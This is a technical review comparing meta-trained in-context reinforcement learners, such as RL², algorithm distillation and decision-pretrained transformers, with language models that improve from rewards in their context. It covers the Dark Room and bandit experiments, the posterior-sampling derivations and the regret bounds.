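# Meta-trained in-context reinforcement learners and language models pretrained on natural text

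## What are meta-trained reinforcement learners, and why compare them with language models?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. A meta-trained reinforcement learner is a neural network trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same family from the attempts and rewards in its input, with its weights fixed. A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. It often does better on a later attempt at a task when its input includes its earlier attempts and their scores, even though nobody collected its training text to teach trial and error. Researchers call both effects in-context reinforcement learning.

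Most of the detailed work concerns purpose-trained networks. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, observe that the field has mostly used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. The systems in wide use are language models, and Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, note that agents built on them increasingly improve by accumulating experience in the input, without any update to their weights. Whether findings about the small networks also hold for language models depends on what the two have in common.

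### Reinforcement learning in a dark room

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used a simple set of tasks called Dark Room. An agent, meaning the program that chooses what to do, starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid in which one square is the goal. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. It receives its own coordinates but not the goal's, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Each attempt lasts 20 steps, after which the agent returns to the centre and the goal stays in the same square. Each of the 81 possible goal squares makes a separate task.

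One attempt, from start to end, is an episode, and the sequence of positions, actions and rewards in it is a trajectory. The state is the situation the agent is in. In Dark Room the agent observes only part of it, since the goal's location belongs to the situation too. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

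v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the next reward, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it first reaches the goal, and γ is 0.9. Under a policy that takes the agent straight to the goal, a square one move away would have a value of 1, and a square three moves away would have a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

At the start the agent has no reason to prefer any direction, so it must explore. In 20 steps it can reach at most 20 of the 80 other squares, so the search may well take several episodes. Once it has found a reward, it should exploit this knowledge by walking straight back to that square, which is never more than eight moves from the centre. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best action throughout. It is easiest to compute in a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average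 rewards are unknown. If one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, every choice of the worse option adds 0.8 to the expected regret.

In ordinary deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights as rewards come in. This is slow. When the first meta-trained networks appeared, the best results on Atari video games took tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed about two hours.

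### How a network can learn with fixed weights

Laskin and colleagues, following earlier work on sequence models, distinguish in-weights learning, which changes the network's parameters, from in-context learning, which changes only its input. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines an online reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to probabilities over actions. A network with fixed weights can meet this definition if its input contains the history.

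Transformers suit this well because they take long sequences as input. The sequence consists of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one, and in a network trained on Dark Room it can stand for a position, an action or a reward. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention part and a feedforward part. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

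hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where *a* is the attention output and *f* the feedforward output. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the current position into a probability for each possible next token or action.

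Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token (this "value" is unrelated to expected reward). It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the dimension of the vectors. In Dark Room, one head could attend mostly to an earlier reward of 1 and carry forward the position where it arrived. Later layers could then turn that position into a move toward it, changing the next action without changing the network's weights.

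### From recurrent networks to transformers

The modern line of meta-trained reinforcement learners began in November 2016, when *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) independently proposed the same idea. Both used recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state, a kind of running memory, from each step to the next.

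RL² learns on two timescales. The training procedure draws a task at random, and the network attempts it for a fixed number of episodes. At each step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when the task changes. In the slow learning, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes on a task. Because the task keeps changing, no single fixed behaviour does well, so the network has to infer from its history which task it faces. This fast learning takes place in the hidden state. Exploration is not programmed in, but as the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training rewards it indirectly, because finding the goal early raises the reward in later episodes.

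Duan and colleagues tried this on mazes with a hidden target, a visual task similar to Dark Room. On small mazes that the network had not met in training, its successful paths took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The network occasionally lost track of the target and searched again. It had trained with two episodes per maze, and when given five, its paths did not keep getting shorter but settled at around 43 steps. On bandits, the trained network performed nearly as well as algorithms designed for them. With five options and 100 choices, it collected 78.7 units of reward, against 78.3 for the Gittins index (a near-optimal method for this setting) and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 options and 500 choices, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices,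 the gap closed. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the slow training had not produced it.

According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the fast learner approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that makes the best use of prior knowledge about the family of tasks, if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. That prior knowledge helps on tasks from the same family but can hurt on others. Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven options, one of which gave a small reward whose exact size revealed which other option gave five times the usual reward. Unlike Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, their trained network chose the informative option once and the best one from then on. But networks trained on bandits whose two options had linked probabilities did worse when the options were independent.

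Later work replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, whose input can hold the trajectories of many episodes at once. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training methods into reinforcement pretraining, which continues the approach of 2016, and supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to predict actions in recorded data. Supervised methods include algorithm distillation, which trains on the learning histories of reinforcement learning algorithms, and decision-pretrained transformers, which train on optimal actions.

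Language models also learn by prediction, with the next token of text as the target. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this as the simple task of predicting the most probable next word or piece of a word in a sequence. A reward in such a sequence is just more text. In RL², the reward appears in the input and also drives the changes to the weights, so training favours networks that use it. Next-token prediction does not have this effect, since the most probable continuation of a record of five failures may be a sixth. Many language models also go through post-training, some of it with rewards, but this too changes the weights and need not involve repeated attempts within one context. If a language model learns from rewards in its input, that ability must therefore have come from something other than an objective designed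 to produce it.

### A weak and a strong sense

"In-context reinforcement learning" can refer to two different claims. In the weak sense, a model's performance improves over successive attempts while its weights stay fixed, which Moeini and colleagues call in-context improvement. In the strong sense, the rewards in the input cause the improvement, so the model would have chosen differently if it had seen the same attempts with different rewards. From here on, the term without a qualifier means the strong sense. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) uses a definition somewhere between the two. It requires a model with fixed parameters to infer the structure of the task from its interaction history and to improve its later actions, and it adds that merely conditioning on a prompt is not enough.

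In a bandit task, the two senses hardly differ, because the rewards are the only evidence about which option is best. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from their network's input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. In programming, however, a model that has five of its own earlier programs in the context may write a better sixth because it can copy or vary them, regardless of the scores shown with them.

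Kwon and colleagues tested this possibility by letting a language model accumulate attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments while changing only the rewards. With true rewards, the model did better than it did without any context. It kept most of that gain when the rewards were flipped, so that the best attempts were marked as the worst, and almost all of it when the rewards were random or missing. So the model improved in the weak sense, but very little of the improvement was of the strong kind. That little appeared on the programming problems, where the model did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

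Other experiments suggest the opposite. Song and colleagues saw performance drop when they set every reward to zero, and they cite this as one of several signs that language models carry out reinforcement learning in context. They call their overall argument a "duck test", meaning that what looks and behaves like reinforcement learning probably is. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that language models learned from their own predictions only when a reward signal was present. These interventions differ in the information they give the model. Setting every reward to zero still provides information, because it marks every attempt as a failure. Removing the rewards takes information away, and flipping them makes it false. Anyone making a claim about the strong sense therefore has to specify which rewards the experimenters changed and what they held constant.

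### Data, behaviour and internal computation

The comparison covers training data, behaviour and internal computation. The first question is whether natural text contains anything like the repeated attempts, with rewards, that meta-trained models learn from. The second is whether language models explore and how they respond when the rewards change. The third is whether the activations hold quantities such as values and prediction errors, and whether similar attention heads carry out the computation.

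An agent's behaviour alone does not show what computation produces it. In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues took rising rewards on new goals as evidence that their transformer had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, proposes a much simpler rule that would produce nearly the same behaviour: if an earlier episode ended in a reward, go to where it ended, and otherwise wander more or less at random. That rule needs no estimate of value and no general method of exploration, but it would still pass the test for the strong sense because the rewards determine where the agent goes. The post offers the rule as a conjecture and does not examine the network's weights. It says that evidence against the conjecture would be a network trained only on Dark Room that could learn a truly different task in context, such as collecting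 keys to open boxes.

The 2016 networks raised the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave theirs a two-step task from neuroscience. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one place gives rewards far more often than the other. When a reward follows a rare transition, an agent that repeats whatever preceded the reward will make the same first choice again, while an agent that plans with knowledge of the transitions will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the same place. The network switched, which neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning. But Wang and colleagues suspected that it did no planning, since a simpler system with a suitable representation of the state can show the same pattern.

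Several other accounts also fit the behaviour of such networks. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that early networks identified the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes that the hidden activity serves as a belief state, which summarises what the history implies about the current task, and reports illustrative experiments in support. The range of possible accounts is even wider for language models. Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model fulfils it, and that memorised fragments, shallow heuristics and more principled circuits can operate side by side in one network.

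Distinguishing between these accounts requires evidence from inside the network. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because an activation may rise and fall with the reward without affecting the choice of action. The more convincing experiments change the activation and check whether the behaviour changes with it.

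## How does training on learning histories produce in-context reinforcement learning?

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict the actions a reinforcement learning algorithm takes while it is learning. Laskin and colleagues introduced it because earlier transformers trained on recorded behaviour could play many games but did not get better at a new game by playing it. Laskin and colleagues blamed the training data. Some models had learned from experts whose behaviour no longer changed, and others from recordings that did contain learning, but in pieces too short to show it. Decision Transformer, an early model of this kind, processed 10 to 17 steps of an Atari game at a time, while a single game can last thousands.

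### From a source algorithm to a transformer

The method has four steps.

1. Take many tasks from one family and run a reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, on each of them separately, from its first random attempts until it has mastered the task.
2. Save every observation, action and reward in order. Each run gives one learning history.
3. Cut random stretches out of these histories, long enough to span several episodes, and train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it in the stretch.
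4. Fix the weights and place the transformer in a new task with an empty context. The context fills with its own observations, actions and rewards, and the oldest drop out once it is full.

The training in step 3 minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here n counts the tasks, t counts the steps, a is the source algorithm's action, h is the history before that step, o is the current observation, and θ is the transformer's weights. In Dark Room, a model that gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 per step. If it gives the source algorithm's action a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The formula has no reward term. Rewards appear only in the history, which is part of the input, and training never directly optimizes the model to earn more of them.

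The transformer improves at test time because the source algorithm improved in the training data. Suppose the source agent moved right from a certain square 60% of the time in recent episodes, and an update has since raised this to 65%. A transformer that only estimates the recent policy will predict 60%. One that has also learned the direction of the updates will predict 65% and have a lower loss. The most accurate predictor therefore infers the recent policy from the context and applies one more update to it. On a new task, the context holds the transformer's own attempts. It produces slightly better actions than those it sees, and these enter the context, so the next prediction builds on better actions.

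In this example the incentive to learn the improvement is small, about 0.005 per step. If the probability had jumped from 60% to 90%, the incentive would be about 0.23, over forty times larger. This is one reason to thin out the histories, which makes the improvement between neighbouring episodes larger. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode in one experiment. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) warn that thinning too much makes learning in context unstable, while thinning too little requires more computation and can slow it.

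### What a perfect predictor would do

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the behaviour of a transformer that minimises this loss exactly. Its probabilities must match the frequencies with which the source algorithm takes each action after a given context x. By Bayes' rule, these are

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

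where M runs over the possible tasks. The first factor is the probability of a task given the context, and the second is the probability that the source algorithm would take action a on that task. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling. The term usually means drawing a likely task and acting optimally for it, whereas this model acts as the source algorithm would at that stage of its learning.

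The equation is informative only because the context is incomplete. A source algorithm is not given the task, so it chooses actions based on its past experience. If the context held all of that experience, it would determine the action probabilities, and the task would drop out of the sum. In practice, the context holds only a few episodes, and the source agent's behaviour also reflects what it learned before them. In Laskin and colleagues' grid experiments, 100 copies of the agent learned together, but each saved history contained the experience of only one. The agent's actions therefore depended on the goal in ways that the episodes in the context could not explain, and a model could predict them better by inferring the goal's location.

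### Four episodes in the dark room

For example, the goal in a Dark Room task might be three squares to the right of the centre and two above it, five moves from the centre. A stretch of four episodes lasts 80 steps. In a stretch from early in the source algorithm's training, the agent wanders and may receive no reward. In a stretch from the middle, it might reach the goal on the fifteenth step of one episode, miss it in the next and reach it on the eleventh step of the one after. In a late stretch, it reaches the goal in five moves in every episode.

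The middle stretch of a learning history is the most instructive. The coordinates where a reward of 1 appeared give the location of the goal, and each reward of 0 rules out a square. The detours show how much the source agent has learned so far. The best guess for the next episode is that the agent will head for the same square a little more directly. In the early stretch, where a model can learn to explore, the best guess is that the agent will keep wandering.

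Data from experts alone would contain only the late stretches of learning histories. Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer on such data and called the method expert distillation. It had the same architecture, loss and context length as the first, so any difference in results had to come from the data. In expert data, each earlier episode shows the route, so a model can predict the next action by copying it. The rewards don't help with this prediction, as *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out, because every episode ends in success and the model never sees what to do after a failure. On a new task, the context starts empty, so the model has no route to copy. The post suggests that such a model may keep walking to some goal square from its training data.

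An experiment by Laskin and colleagues fits this explanation. They filled the context with episodes from a partly trained source agent and let both models continue from there. The expert-distilled model improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the episodes it had received. The algorithm-distilled model kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the episodes in its context were better.

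Copying also helps with learning histories, though less. Once the source agent has begun to find the goal, its walks reveal the goal's location even without the rewards. A model that relied on the walks alone would do well in training but fail on a new task, where its own first walks hold no information about the goal. The success of algorithm distillation on new tasks therefore suggests that the transformer uses the rewards, but Laskin and colleagues did not test this by removing the rewards.

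### Results on bandits, grids and a water maze

The bandit experiment had ten options and 100 choices per task. In training, the rewards were under odd-numbered options 95% of the time, and at test they were under even-numbered ones 95% of the time. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit method that favors options with a high average reward so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. On tasks like those in training, both algorithm distillation and RL² learned reliably, while expert distillation did somewhat better than chance. When the pattern was reversed, only algorithm distillation still learned, and it did nearly as well as UCB. RL² had been trained for reward on tasks where the rewards were usually under odd-numbered options, so it made sense for it to learn to prefer them. UCB has no such preference, and the transformer trained to imitate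 it apparently did not learn one from the data.

Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for Dark Room and a harder variant, Key-to-Door, using A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel. In Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1, within 50 steps. The key and door can each be on any of 81 squares, which gives 6,561 tasks, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer came close to the maximum reward on mostly unseen tasks. On the grid tasks, it matched the final performance of RL², which was trained for a billion steps and served as an approximate upper bound. It also learned in a 17-by-17 version of Dark Room that gives a single reward per episode.

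In Watermaze, the agent sees images instead of coordinates. It swims through a three-dimensional pool with patterned walls, looking for a hidden platform that can be anywhere, so there are infinitely many tasks. After training on 4,000 histories, the transformer came within 13% of RL². Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in Dark Room, its larger version and Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to luck, because each episode starts on a random square that is sometimes near the key.

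On new tasks, the transformer needed far fewer steps than the source algorithm, including when the source was a single agent. Laskin and colleagues ran such an agent on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and trained a transformer on every tenth episode. The transformer learned much faster than the agent. But this comparison counts only the steps on the new task. The source algorithm starts each task untrained, while the transformer has already trained on thousands of histories from the same family of tasks. The source algorithm also ended with a slightly higher reward.

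Thinning the learning histories does not remove the source algorithm's weaknesses. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* finds that these transformers inherit poor behaviour, mainly because the algorithms they imitate update their policies gradually. The paper addresses this by having the transformer also predict each action's outcome, so that it can compare outcomes before it acts.

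### Histories that no algorithm produced

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) generated training histories without a source algorithm. They started from a policy that already knew the goal and made it take a random action with probability ε. In each history, ε started at 1, so the agent moved entirely at random, and fell a little after every action until it reached 0. The resulting data resembled a learning history, even though the policy never learned anything while generating it. Transformers trained on this data found new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door about as well as those trained on real histories, and far better than those trained on expert data.

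The noisy agent's data did not come from a learning rule, so a transformer trained on it cannot be copying a learning rule. The agent's actions depend directly on the goal, so the best predictor estimates which goal is likely and how random the agent currently is. Ma and colleagues' equation suggests that a transformer can learn to do this. Transformers trained on real learning histories may learn much the same thing, in which case success in Dark Room is weak evidence that they run anything like A3C.

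The policy behind the noise doesn't have to be good, either. Zisman and colleagues stopped the decay early, so even the best episodes in the data contained many random moves. In Dark Room, where their agent received a reward for every step it spent on the goal, the best policy in the data averaged 6.36 per episode, 40% of the optimum, while the transformer reached 14.08. The transformer also beat the best policy in the data in Key-to-Door, by 1.74 to 1.0, and in Watermaze, by 0.92 to 0.52. Part of this gain may come from favouring the most frequent action on each square, which was still the right one because the remaining errors were random.

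When the policy behind the Key-to-Door data earned only 15% of the maximum, the transformer learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, which was seldom reached in the data. The transformer's performance also depended on how quickly the behavior in the data improved. Zisman and colleagues held the amount of data constant and varied the number of episodes over which ε decayed from 200 to 10,000, and the transformer did best at 2,000. They suggest that a faster decay leaves too little exploration in the data, and that a slower one makes the improvement too faint to detect within one context. Moeini and colleagues cite a related result from 2023, in which the rate of improvement in the training data influenced how quickly the model improved at test time.

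*Cross-Episodic Curriculum for Transformer Agents* (2023) instead orders episodes by learning progress, task difficulty or demonstrator skill, and trains with the same loss.

In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used real histories but favoured those that scored well for improvement and stability. The improvement score is based on a history's average reward per episode and the gap between its best and worst episodes. The stability score falls when the reward drops from one episode to the next. The higher the sum of the two scores, the more likely a history was to stay in the data. On four grid environments, filtering raised the average reward of algorithm distillation by 8.8%. When random agents had produced 30% of the histories, the gain was 27.8%. Most of that gain came from Dark Room, where reward rose by 90.7%,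 while two of the other three environments gained less than 6%. In Dark Room, scores that balanced improvement and stability worked better than either alone. Because the improvement score includes average reward, these experiments do not show whether filtering helped by favouring histories that improve or histories with higher reward overall.

### How much history the context must hold

Laskin and colleagues trained several models on one of the grid environments, varying only the length of the context. Learning began to appear when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. When a new episode starts, a one-episode context still contains most of the previous episode, which is enough to show where a reward appeared.

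Harder tasks can require a much longer context. Beaussant and Mounsif tested simulated robots with Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of its input. Its computation therefore grows more slowly with input length than a transformer's. One task was to make a two-legged "cheetah" run at a target speed that the model could not observe. Only the model whose context held the entire thinned history learned this properly. In a simpler task, reaching for a hidden point with a two-jointed arm, a shorter context led to faster learning.

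Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of forgetting with a bandit task interrupted halfway. The agent makes 50 choices, goes through meaningless steps with no reward, and then makes 50 more choices among the same options. Without the interruption, all their models matched UCB. With it, a transformer whose context held 50 steps lost everything it had learned and had to explore again. A transformer whose context held 300 steps handled an interruption of 50 steps, the length used in training. It did much worse with interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, even though the early choices were still in its context, probably because it had never trained on sequences that long.

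Their own method, recurrent algorithm distillation, uses a second transformer to compress older steps into a few vectors, which stay in the context alongside the most recent steps. It matched UCB at both of the longer interruptions. In Dark Room it earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation with about a fifth of the computation per action. It is harder to train, because the learning signal has to pass back through many rounds of compression.

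### The conditions on the data

These experiments point to five conditions under which predicting recorded actions produces in-context reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested some of them directly and built the others into their environments. Whether natural text meets any of these conditions is a separate question.

- Many tasks: tested. Laskin and colleagues trained models on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks. With 18 or fewer, the models learned nothing on new tasks. With 37 to 151 they learned a little, and the best results came with 1,212 and 2,424. The number depends on the family of tasks, since Beaussant and Mounsif needed only 15 to 70 for their robots. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) finds a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning: as tasks and model size increase, transformers go from memorising tasks to identifying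 them and then to learning in general.

- Goals that the agent cannot read from its observations: assumed. Laskin and colleagues chose their environments this way, since a model that can see the goal has no need for trial and error. They did not compare hidden goals with visible ones. Hiding the goal may not be enough, either. In one of Beaussant and Mounsif's tasks, pushing an object to an unknown place, models with short contexts almost solved new tasks at the first attempt.

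- Visible rewards: assumed for algorithm distillation. The failure of expert distillation shows that rewards are no help if they never vary, but expert data also lack exploration. The direct test would be to train on the same histories with the rewards removed. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks fell to chance without reward, but they had learned by a different method.

- Attempts in order of improvement: partly tested. Expert distillation removes the order and the failures together, so its poor results cannot show which of them matters. Zisman and colleagues' experiments show that the pace of improvement matters and that the improvement can be artificial. None of these experiments shuffled the episodes of a learning history and left everything else the same. Order is also not necessary for every method, because decision-pretrained transformers learn from unordered interactions when the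 training data supply the optimal action.

- A context that spans several episodes: tested, with an exact length that varies by task. The interrupted bandit suggests that the model must also have learned to use information from that far back.

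## How does training on optimal actions produce in-context reinforcement learning?

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a given state from a set of past interactions with the task. The DPT learns from these best actions rather than from another agent's progress toward them, so the interactions can come from an agent that acts at random and never improves.

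### From random interactions to an optimal action

Each training example takes four steps to build.

1. Draw a task from the family, for instance one goal square in Dark Room.
2. Collect a set of interactions with that task, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
3. Draw a query state, independently of the interactions.
4. Label the query state with the action that an optimal policy for this task would take there.

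The transformer receives the interactions and the query state, and training minimises

L(θ) = −E[Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)]

Here s is the query state, a* is the optimal action, Dⱼ contains the first j interactions, and M_θ is the probability the transformer gives to an action. The transformer has to predict a* from one interaction, from two, and so on up to the full set.

As in algorithm distillation, rewards enter only through the input. But when the interactions in the input are random, the model cannot do well by copying them. In a random walk through Dark Room, only the rewards carry information about the goal, so a model that ignored them could not tell one task from another. A drawback of the method is that someone must know the optimal action in every training task.

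After training, the model can be used offline or online. Offline, it receives a set of interactions already collected from a new task and takes the most probable action in each state. Online, it starts with no interactions, samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, and adds each completed episode to the context.

### Why an ideal predictor performs posterior sampling

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. Suppose that arm 1 of a bandit is the right label in 80% of the training examples that share a certain context. A model that gives arm 1 a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. Raising the probability to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.93, because the other 20% of examples become very costly. The ideal model therefore outputs

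M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

where τ runs over the possible tasks and π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. This is the equation that Ma and colleagues derived for algorithm distillation, with the optimal policy in place of the source algorithm's. Posterior sampling draws a task with probability P(τ | D) and takes the optimal action for it, which produces each action exactly as often as the equation prescribes. Drawing an action from the ideal model's output is therefore equivalent to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the process as three implicit steps: form a posterior over tasks, draw a task from it, and follow that task's optimal policy. The equation fixes only how often each action occurs, and a network could match those frequencies without carrying out the three steps.

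A simple example is a bandit with two equally likely tasks. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In task B, these probabilities are swapped. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after some results have been observed, by multiplying the probabilities of those results under each task and rescaling the two products to sum to one.

| Interactions so far | Weight of task A | Weight of task B | Probability of arm 1 |
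|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success on arm 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two successes on arm 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Success, then failure, on arm 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Failure, then success, on arm 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

With an empty context, the ideal model picks an arm at random. After one success on arm 1, it still picks arm 2 one time in five. The model explores because it is uncertain which arm is optimal, even though the training objective has no term that rewards exploration.

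Posterior sampling is not optimal in this bandit. Both arms give equally good evidence about the task, so a Bayes-optimal agent (the ideal for RL²) would always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. After one success on arm 1, this agent's expected regret on the next choice is 0.12, compared with 0.19 for posterior sampling.

The result also depends on the loss. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that with a squared loss, which suits continuous actions such as prices, the ideal predictor outputs the average of the optimal actions. If the best price is equally likely to be 4 or 10, the predictor sets it at 7. They construct tasks on which such a predictor never explores enough and keeps losing reward at a constant rate, though their trained transformers did not show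 this problem.

### Why the source of the interactions can drop out

The probability of a context under a given task is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the agent chose the action and the probability of the result. If the agent chose using only its earlier interactions, the action probabilities are the same for every task and cancel in Bayes' rule. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant. They prove that two compliant sources covering the same contexts lead to the same ideal model, even if one chooses actions at random and the other is an excellent learning algorithm.

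Expert data are not compliant, because the expert knows the task. If the contexts for the two-task bandit came from an expert who picks the better arm 90% of the time, a single failure on arm 1 would have a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under task A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 under task B. The ideal probability for arm 1 would then be 0.69, rather than the 0.2 implied by the failure alone, because the expert's choice outweighs the reward. A model trained on such contexts and then run online would treat its own first guess as evidence that the guess was right.

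### Results on bandits and in Dark Room

In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, each bandit had five options with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the contexts held up to 500 noisy rewards. Online, the trained model had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling. Offline, it matched Thompson sampling and did better than always choosing the option with the highest average so far. That rule can pick a worse option that was rarely tried but happened to give a high reward.

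The model could also do better than the algorithm that produced its contexts. In linear bandits, the options share hidden features, so a reward from one option gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues collected contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The transformer had much lower regret than that algorithm, close to that of LinUCB, which receives the features in advance.

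Their Dark Room was a ten-by-ten grid with 100 steps per episode, with 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. When the context held random interactions with an average total reward of 1.1, the decision-pretrained transformer earned 61.5 per episode on the new goals. It typically walked straight to the goal if the random data included a visit there. Algorithm distillation did well with expert data in its context but worse with random data. This fits its training, which teaches it to predict behaviour somewhat better than what the context shows. Online, the decision-pretrained transformer solved the new tasks faster than algorithm distillation on average and reached a higher final reward than RL². It also learned from images in a three-dimensional room, where the agent had to find out which of four coloured boxes was the target.

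To separate the effect of the training target from the effect of the data, Lee and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on the 80 goals. They took the contexts from the agents' recorded episodes and the labels from the agents' learned policies. A model trained this way performed about as well as the one trained on optimal labels, and it outperformed algorithm distillation trained on the same episodes. Approximate labels are therefore good enough here, and the advantage over algorithm distillation came from the training target.

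### What the proof assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that the model performs posterior sampling, assuming that it fits the training distribution exactly for every context it may receive. The proof also requires that the contexts be compliant and that posterior sampling use the training distribution of tasks as its prior.

For tasks with several steps, the proof requires a change to the method. Posterior sampling draws one task per episode and keeps to it, whereas the plain model draws a new action at each step. If the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the plain model may step left and then step back. The version in the proof also receives the states and actions of the current episode, so a step left makes another step left more likely. The experiments used the plain version. In bandits, where an episode is a single choice, the two versions are the same.

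Under these assumptions, expected regret over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. The bound still holds when the test tasks are distributed differently from the training tasks, as long as no task is more likely at test than in training by more than a fixed factor.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the exact fit with an approximate one. They assume that some setting of the network's weights comes close to the ideal predictor, and they support this by constructing weights that approximate Thompson sampling. With rewards of at most 1 in size, the gap between the total reward of the trained model and that of Thompson sampling is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

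c · T² · √R · (√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε)

T is the number of steps, n the number of training trajectories, N a measure of how many different behaviours the network can represent, ε the error of its best weights, and c a constant. R, the distribution ratio, measures how much the contexts Thompson sampling would produce differ from those in the training data.

Algorithm distillation has R = 1 because the algorithm it imitates also produced the contexts, but even a perfect imitation would perform only as well as that algorithm. Training on optimal actions leads to Thompson sampling even when the contexts are poor, provided there is enough data. The amount needed can be enormous because, as Wang and colleagues note, R can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In the two-task bandit, Thompson sampling soon settles on one arm, while a random agent has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of choosing that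 arm 100 times in a row. R therefore grows roughly as 2ᵀ, and the guarantee becomes useless long before 100 steps.

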